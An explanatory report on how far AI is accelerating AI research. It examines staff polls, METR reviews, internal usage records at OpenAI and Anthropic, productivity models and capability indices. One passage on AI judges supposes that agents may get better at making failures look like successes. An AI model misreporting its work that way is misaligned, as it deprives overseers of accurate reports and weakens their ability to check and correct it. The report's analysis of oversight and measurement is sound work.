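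Automatic checking gives models feedback during training. It also lets a model that fails nine times out of ten still be useful, because the checker discards the failures before a mathematician spends time on them.

Even in mathematics, the number of solved problems may exaggerate how much faster the field is advancing. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Someone still has to read the proofs and work out which ideas in them are useful elsewhere. That work can't be checked automatically, and it takes longer when there are 722 manuscripts to read.

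### When each idea needs an experiment

AI research has some of the advantages of mathematics, since agents can often check a change quickly. This helps explain why the largest speed-ups in this section come from rewriting code, where a test takes minutes and the running time shows whether the change worked.

But testing many ideas in AI research requires an expensive experiment. Suppose that one in three of a good researcher's ideas works, and one in ten of an AI's. If each test costs $100, the researcher spends $300 per success and the AI spends $1,000, but the AI's speed easily makes up for the difference. If each test is a training run that costs $1 million, the AI spends $7 million more per success, and its speed doesn't reduce that expense. The success rate that was good enough for OpenAI's mathematics would be far too low for experiments this expensive.

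Even tests on very small models can use a lot of computing power. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models worked on their own in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. Each run had eight high-end chips for up to eight days, or up to 1,536 chip-hours. By comparison, Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code uses an ordinary processor.

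Researchers avoid much of the cost by testing ideas on small models first. The evidence from mathematics applies least to this step, because a correct proof stays correct, while a method that works on a small model may not improve a large one. This happened when Wen and colleagues tried their agents' method on Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that tests a thousand ideas on small models will also find more flukes than a person who tests ten, so it will need more large experiments to rule them out, unless it gets better at predicting which results will hold for large models.

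Clark and Anthropic answer the worry about judgement by pointing out that big new ideas, such as the Transformer, arrive years apart. They say most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and AI is already good at much of that. If people spend their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, each of them can direct far more research than before, even if AI never develops good research taste. Clark also co-wrote Anthropic's account, so this counts as one argument.

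The argument works well for the repairs, because when a training run crashes, everybody agrees on the goal and the fix either works or doesn't. It works less well for "making something larger", because somebody has to choose what to enlarge, and a company can make only a few such attempts. The tests measure AI's judgement least well on these choices. Anthropic's next-step comparison covers decisions with hours or days of work at stake, and no published test has compared AI with people on decisions that commit a large share of a company's chips.

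## What researchers say in surveys and interviews

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up a company's researchers is to ask them. For an unreleased model, outsiders have little other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to its threshold using Anthropic's figure of a fourfold uplift, which comes from a staff poll in March 2026.

### The fourfold figure

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), one of the safety documents the company publishes with its models, describes an informal poll on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The poll asked people how many times as much they had produced in the past week as they would have without any AI model. The eight possible answers were 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, and 20 or more. An example told people to count only core projects that their team would have done anyway. A quick guess was enough, and anyone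 who had not made real use of Claude Mythos Preview could skip the poll.

The 130 respondents chose to take part, so keen users may be over-represented. The reported figure of 4 was not one of the answer options. The system cards describe it as the geometric mean of widely spread answers, but Anthropic's later account calls it the median, in which case the middle respondent presumably chose 3 or 5.

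Anthropic believes the true uplift was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought about the subtleties of the question, and that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their own gains. It trusts the poll more for tracking changes over time.

Anthropic's polls so far are hard to compare, though. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported 16 estimates, ranging from 30% to 700% more output, with a mean of 152% more, or about 2.5 times as much. This was an ordinary mean, which one high answer can raise a lot. Without the highest answer, 8 times, it falls to about 2.2. According to METR, the survey for Opus 4.5 also had fewer than 20 participants. An older form, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked how much more people got done "than before" and offered answers in bands of 20 percentage points. The rise from 2.5 to 4 may therefore come partly from changes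 in the question, the people asked and the kind of average.

### A survey used to rule out danger

Anthropic also used the survey that produced the 16 uplift estimates for Opus 4.6 in a February 2026 risk report, which argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had already passed most of the company's automatic tests, so the argument relied mainly on the opinions of the same 16 employees. They had also judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

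Anthropic shared the questions and other unpublished material with METR, which found serious weaknesses. One of the main objections in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked reassuring.

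METR also doubted that employees could judge this accurately, especially what a model they had used only briefly might do with better tools. It considered this and the coarse answers more serious problems than the small sample.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level it was supposed to rule in or out, and the table with the key question described capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

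Five of the 16 people at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Since it followed up only the worrying answers, corrections could only make the model look less capable. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

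METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but published no objection and removed nothing.

For the feedback loop, METR's most important criticism is that even a perfect survey about AI replacing researchers would miss an acceleration that happens while they keep their jobs. Progress could speed up enormously if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis, and people only set the overall direction.

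Anthropic next surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview, keeping the 50% cut-off. It reports that one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had an even chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. About 13 thought the model could already manage a day-long task at that level, but only about two thought it understood the organisation's priorities well enough.

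### Doing more, and doing more that matters

A researcher can honestly report a large gain in speed that adds little to the research. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works the other 36 hours at the usual pace. The same work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so AI made the week's work 3.9 times as fast. But this person would never have built the website without AI, and it may hardly matter to the project.

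Anthropic's poll tried to exclude such work by limiting the question to core projects. METR suspects that people count it anyway.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate AI's effect on their speed from its effect on the value of their work. The median participant reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three different ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The participants were not a random sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

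METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It had doubts about two others and too little information on another two. The last person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought the gain was mostly in quantity.

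In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, people at Anthropic said several times that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The company checked and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or different in kind. In some of the apparent discoveries, the model had competently carried out a person's idea.

Participants in METR's survey also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 estimate is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they got from AI, when they were measured working at 0.84 times their speed without it. Nobody knows whether people still overestimate by the same proportion, but if they do, a reported 2 means about 1.3, and Anthropic's 4 means about 2.7.

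### What a real fourfold gain would mean

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the fourfold figure literally to see what would follow. He defines a stricter measure, "serial labour acceleration". This is how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work, at everything including meetings and thinking, for the company to be indifferent between having that speedup without AI and working at normal speed with AI.

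This differs from having several times as many employees, which is worth less because people have to coordinate and some work can't be divided. It also differs from asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI, which is close to the question in Anthropic's poll.

Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had a serial labour acceleration of 4. His rough guess was 1.55, or 1.75 for engineering alone. If he came to believe the figure was 4, his median forecast for AI that automates coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3, and his forecast for AI that matches people at AI research from five years to about 2.5. Most of the change would come from learning that AI was already more capable than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress afterwards.

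To convert uplift into pace, he assumes that research speed depends on labour and experiment compute. If *S* is the serial labour acceleration and *C* is the increase in experiment compute, research goes

*S*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. With compute growing as it would have anyway, the overall pace is therefore

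2/3 × *S*^0.55 + 1/3

times the old one. An *S* of 4 gives about 1.75. To double the pace, research has to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes an *S* of about 5.3.

Other estimates of the uplift needed for the same result are much higher. Greenblatt reads the model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, as requiring an uplift of about 8. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Applying that multiple to the poll's uplift figure gives about 40.

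The table shows the weight labour needs in Greenblatt's formula to produce each figure. The first weight is his, and the others are calculated by keeping his two-thirds share for algorithms.

| Conversion | Uplift needed to double the pace | Exponent on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3 | 0.55 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt reads it | 8 | 0.44 |
| Anthropic, if the observed uplift is 4 | 40 | 0.25 |
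| Anthropic, if the observed uplift is really 1.55 | 15.5 | 0.33 |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far extra labour helps when the supply of chips doesn't change. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for his exponent. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the uplift needed from 21 to 3.7, a range that includes the AI Futures figure and one reading of Anthropic's. In his formula, labour can also replace compute without limit. If the two are strong complements, research might never go 2.5 times as fast without more chips, however productive the staff became.

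Another part of the disagreement is about what the figure of 4 measures. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's poll mostly captures a general impression, and he suggests the company may mean only that the pace will double when the poll result reaches 40. That would be a much weaker claim than saying that the pace would only double if staff really worked 40 times as fast. Anthropic also mentions diminishing returns to research, which Greenblatt leaves out because his formula describes the immediate effect. The company did not publish its calculation with the estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much each difference matters.

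The two sides' figures differ, but they imply similar rates of AI progress today. With Greenblatt's uplift of 1.55 and exponent of 0.55, AI progress goes about 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI. With an uplift of 4 and the exponent of 0.25 implied by Anthropic's estimate, it goes about 1.3 times as fast. The choice of exponent makes a bigger difference as uplift grows. At an uplift of 10, progress would go 2.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.55 and 1.5 times as fast with an exponent of 0.25.

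### What 25 researchers expected

Interviews can bring out the reasons behind such estimates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits. The interviewers found them through relevant papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, so most had probably thought about the subject more than their colleagues had.

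Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a gradual path from AI tools to agents to AI that does research alone. Beyond that point, their predictions diverged. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Twenty considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

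Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release such a model, half expected them to keep it for their own use and a fifth expected a public release. The others thought it would depend on the company or the government. The reasons for keeping it private were that a rival could use the model to catch up, and that chips might be worth more running AI systems that do research than serving customers. One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. The reasons for releasing it were that companies need revenue and have to impress investors.

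Most researchers at the companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. University researchers were more divided, and several thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that current language models could have groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those will be. The student still expected AI to find significantly more efficient training methods within a year or two.

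Both groups explained the difference. People at the companies said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism after decades of broken promises about AI, and one said raising the idea could make a person look like a crackpot. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and the companies have a financial interest in making big promises.

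In the interviews, a company researcher planned on AI's time horizon doubling every four months and thought it might reach 40 hours after five more doublings, in spring 2027. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was already about a working week in autumn 2026. This supports the company researchers' view of how fast AI would take on longer tasks. It is little help in resolving the academics' main doubt, because METR's tasks hardly measure whether AI can come up with important new ideas.

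The comparison between the groups is only suggestive because each group had few people, one author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts comparing the groups.

### Asking better questions

METR recommends asking how long people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work of equal value. This wording avoids the problem with the website, because nobody has to imagine building it by hand. METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, since they see more than their own work. For forecasts, its review of the risk report suggests wording questions neutrally and letting people give any percentage, or at least offering an option such as "below 1%".

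Redwood Research's Greenblatt would rather hear from a few employees who understand exactly what each kind of uplift means than from a representative sample. METR's results give this some support. In addition to its question about time, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, an employer would need to hire to replace them. These answers should have been higher than the answers about time, because copies have to coordinate, but they were not clearly higher. Many respondents may have based both answers on the same general impression of AI's usefulness. However, people who have studied the subject may let their theories influence their answers. METR can't be sure, for example, whether its own staff's low estimates were more accurate or an overcorrection.

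Survey answers might be more reliable if they had real consequences. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of better work. It suggests asking what employers would pay, and actually taking the tools away from some participants. Surveying the same people every few months would also show whether their forecasts came true.

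Even careful answers require researchers to imagine how a month of work would have gone without AI, which gets harder as they forget how they worked without it. Individual answers also can't be added up to estimate how much faster the company is working, because two researchers may each have saved a week on experiments that then waited in the same queue for chips or tested the same idea. Researchers can describe their own work accurately without knowing whether the next model will be finished any sooner.

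## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal records show

AI companies also keep automatic records of how their researchers work, so the data don't depend on anyone's memory. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from these records. The figures measure inputs (how much AI the staff use), activity (such as the amount of code written or the number of experiments run), and outcomes (such as how often an agent finishes its task). Inputs are the easiest to count and have grown fastest, but outcomes are a better guide to whether the loop is speeding up.

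### How much AI the researchers use

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 worth, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI updated these figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The October figures were $2,400 and $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found a similar rate of growth.

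These amounts are what a customer would pay at OpenAI's list prices, not what the company spends. They can rise without extra work if researchers switch to more expensive models, or if a new model writes more text for the same task. The amount of text is an even worse guide to productivity. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the pieces of words that a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, but OpenAI's research plainly did not get 50 times faster.

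OpenAI also added up its agents' running time across the research organisation, converted it into eight-hour days, and compared it with the time its people worked. In mid-August there were 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, up from less than one before June. By October there were 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The August figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce, as The Rundown AI points out, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. If an agent finishes in two hours a task that would take a person six, this counts as a quarter of an agent-workday, although the agent did three-quarters of a person's day. If another agent spends 16 hours on a bug and makes no progress, this counts as two agent-workdays. The ratio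 can therefore understate or overstate the work done. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. Even if agents did add that much labour, research would speed up by less, because experiments would still have to wait for chips.

Answers to a hypothetical question in the November report suggest a much smaller benefit, though they are still only staff opinion. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are as valuable as 100 without, agents make each person about two-thirds more valuable.

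*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent hours at the company outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August. Anthropic's ratio covers interactive agents, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so comparing the two does not show that Anthropic relies more on AI than OpenAI does. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

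### More code and more experiments

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a widely shared post that misreported this as a share of engineers. Claude's true share may be higher, because the records miss some of its work and other software generated some of the remaining code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

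The amount of code merged per person is a better guide to speed than either percentage, because an engineer who dictated every line to Claude would have a share of 100% and might be no faster than before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would imply a larger rise, because output was flat until 2024 and already climbing in 2025.

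Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The fixes were useful, but the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on them.

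The average could also rise if the company hired more productive people. Wilmers and colleagues addressed this by following the same employees over time, and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is the closest the published records come to a comparison group, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because employees did not adopt the tools at random. For example, someone may start using an agent just when a large coding project begins.

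At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026 since the data began in January 2025. Use of the company's coding agent, Codex, rose over the same period, but so did the supply of computing power. Researchers with more computing power would probably have run more experiments anyway, and OpenAI did not separate the two effects.

An increase in chips is a harder way to explain the decline in requests for help. Fewer OpenAI researchers now ask other teams for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests have moved. Several teams also noticed falling attendance at their office hours for failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. More experiments should have produced more problems to ask about, so agents have probably replaced some of this help.

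OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal share, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. But a decision takes far fewer words than a program, so the share of output understates the importance of any planning that agents do.

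### What eight times as much code could mean for research

Code is only one part of research. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what uplift the eightfold figure implies, in an analysis that some colleagues at METR disagree with. In the simplest version,

research output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If AI helps only with coding and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

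This version fixes the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, σ, at 1. Kwa then lets it vary. If AI makes each hour of coding *S* times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the way that is best for their research, the uplift *U* is

*U* = (*a* × *S*^(σ − 1) + 1 − *a*)^(1/(σ − 1))

and the amount of code rises by a factor of *S*^σ × *U*^(1 − σ). Since that factor is known to be 8, each value of σ allows only one combination of *S* and *U*.

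| σ | Gain per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes. When σ is low, extra code is little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster. When σ is high, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. Kwa considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible because they would require even larger speedups. At σ = 0, useful code could at most double, because researchers who already spent half their time on other work could at most double that work.

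The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. The simple formula gives an uplift of exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 1.7 if they spent a quarter. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but keeps it at one half throughout.

The new lines of code may also be worth less than the old ones. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines per task when they could use AI; the central estimate was 1.83 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is 2.1. If half of that remaining code is barely useful, the uplift falls to 1.5.

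Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and the newer models did not seem much wordier, which is a good reason to think most of the later increase is real. But people who produce this much code may stop reading it closely, so it could become bloated whichever model wrote it.

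AI probably also speeds up low-stakes code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. After adjusting for both this and wordier code, Kwa gets an uplift of around 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The weakest assumption is that researchers use their time in the way that most benefits research. The formula estimates the value of the extra code from people's choice to write it. That inference fails if they write it because agents are fun to use or managers notice it. Nate Rush, who helped run METR's developer trials, objected that plausible allowances for wordiness and low-value code would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, which implies an uplift of 1.6. The eightfold figure may also include work on Anthropic's products, which does little to speed up research.

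Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in March 2026, in a quarter when code per person was 5.8 times the baseline. Kwa's model gives a 2.4-fold uplift for that quarter. The model could underestimate the uplift in one respect, because it leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis.

The code figures support an uplift of 1.5 to 2.8 better than an uplift of 8. By Greenblatt's conversion, research would then be about 1.25 to 1.8 times as fast as without AI. Greenblatt attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which uplift does not change, so overall progress would be only about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

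### How often agents finish the job

OpenAI's outcome figures come from an AI system that reads records of agents' work, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. Agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success varies even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. An average over many tasks may therefore not describe any particular researcher's experience.

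An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can still save time. Suppose a task would take three hours by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23%, the average time is 2.8 hours, about 6% less. At 46%, it is 2.1 hours, which makes the researcher 1.4 times as fast. Researchers can do better by not delegating tasks that agents usually fail, but they may do worse if checking takes longer or they miss an error.

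These rates imply a time horizon of a few hours at most, far below GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week on METR's tasks. This is another sign of the gap between benchmarks and real work, though the two horizons are hard to compare directly because OpenAI's average covers whatever agents its researchers used and tasks that depend on the company's own code.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI also reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months, so the claim can't mean that the system works reliably without help.

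Anthropic reports higher success rates, but defines success differently. A copy of Claude reads each session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate was 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. One of these tasks began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

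In September, Anthropic added a measure of the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

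This is a stricter test than whether Claude writes most of the code, since an engineer can decide each step and still have Claude write every line. It also differs from OpenAI's success rate, which covers only tasks that people chose to delegate. If Claude's 26% had all been work that people would otherwise have done, and supervising it took no time, Amdahl's law would give an uplift of 1.35. The contribution could be smaller because supervision takes time, or larger because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

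The most important outcome for the feedback loop is whether agents contribute ideas that improve the next model, and OpenAI's interviews contain a little evidence on this. Staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the main training run of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement. The interviews don't show how much those insights improved the model, or how soon people would have had them without Codex.

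### Harder tasks, lenient judges and no control group

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change over time. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers delegate only serving-code tasks at first, and monitoring later makes up 40% of the tasks they delegate, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 47% even though the agents have not improved.

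The task mix can also hide progress. When a model gets better, people give it harder problems, so its success rate may stay the same or fall. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI warns that its figures do not isolate changes in the agents' ability. The agents almost certainly improved, because tests that use the same tasks for every model show large gains over the same period, but the doubling from 23% to 46% may overstate or understate that improvement. OpenAI could measure it better by giving its current agents a sample of the tasks from March.

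An AI judge can score huge numbers of sessions, but it may accept a wrong result that is reported confidently. If the judge made mistakes at a constant rate, the measured rise in success would be smaller than the real one. It would be a more serious problem if the judge became more lenient, or if agents became better at making failures look like successes.

Anthropic's definition also has a weakness in that it treats the absence of corrections as a sign of success. A user who no longer reads the agent's work won't correct its mistakes. Employees could not read everything their agents write, so some of the measured rise in success may come from less checking. OpenAI's September analysis avoided part of this problem by including only tasks whose outcome the AI judge could verify, but those tasks may be easier for agents than ones whose results are hard to check. Both companies could measure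 the judge's errors by having experts review a random sample of sessions without seeing its verdicts.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved without AI, and perfect scoring would not fill it. Between early and late 2026, the companies got better agents, but they also hired people, bought chips and changed their priorities. For example, OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, and the company linked this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and a security incident in July.

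A fair comparison doesn't require taking AI away from anyone. The companies in the Copilot trials gave a random group of developers early access, and OpenAI or Anthropic could likewise give each new model to a random group of research teams a few weeks before the rest. Like METR's pilot with two Claude models, this would measure the gain from one model to the next, but in ordinary research work. A few weeks may be too short to show an effect on research quality, and teams that share code would benefit from each other's tools, which would make the measured gain too small.

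Outsiders would still need access to check the results. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR already had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

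## Has AI progress as a whole sped up? Capability trends and an outside assessment of Anthropic

Company records show that researchers are using more AI and handing it longer tasks, but they don't show whether the next model is better than it would have been without AI's help. Scores on capability tests are a more direct check. If the loop is speeding up AI progress, scores should be rising faster than they used to. Other causes could also make them rise faster, so evidence that AI's help was the cause would still be needed.

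### How an index measures progress

A single benchmark is a poor record of several years of progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly everything right. A capabilities index puts many benchmarks on one scale. The usual method, item response theory, is also used to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies it to mathematics questions by assuming that a model answers a question correctly with probability

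1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1, a model two units better succeeds 88% of the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best match all the results. Not every model has to take every test, as long as the tests overlap enough.

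The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The points have no natural meaning, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that progress itself is steady. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suspects that the scores may tend to form straight lines because people write harder benchmarks in response to better models.

Researchers can look for a speed-up by comparing a straight line through the scores with a line that bends. The bent line always fits past data at least as well, because it can bend to follow noise. Epoch AI therefore tests eight kinds of curve on data they were not fitted to. It fits each curve to the scores of models released up to some date, predicts the scores from the following six months, then adds another model and repeats. The best curve has the smallest average error.

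### The 2024 speed-up

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon also began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

The likely cause is reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, the best score rose only about 6.5 points. OpenAI then released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September, and by December the full version, o1, had raised the best score by another 10 points. The estimated break in April comes before both releases, so its date is approximate.

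On three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, two separate trend lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. If AI had been speeding up research in general, the other models should have improved faster too, although companies may have put less work into them. AI was probably not much help with research yet. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, it slowed experienced programmers down.

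The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed a speedup. The other three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may have changed less.

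### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

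The measured speedup depends heavily on where the trend is split. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump, gives two of Anthropic's results. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the split one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 67.4 figure covers only two months, so it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

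After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify behind the jump came from human research without significant help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubted that the loop was responsible, because the models used to build Mythos Preview had not made researchers productive enough. He thought it more likely that the jump was a fluke or that Anthropic had increased training compute unusually sharply. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic may also have been catching up, since Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry trend when outsiders converted its scores to Epoch AI's scale.

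Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only about one point above Anthropic's old trend, while Mythos Preview was nearly six points above it. This is weak evidence against a lasting acceleration, since Mythos Preview had little time to help build anything in nine days. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, includes scores from later models, some unreleased. The project ran inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared its forecasts for a future model. METR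 took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

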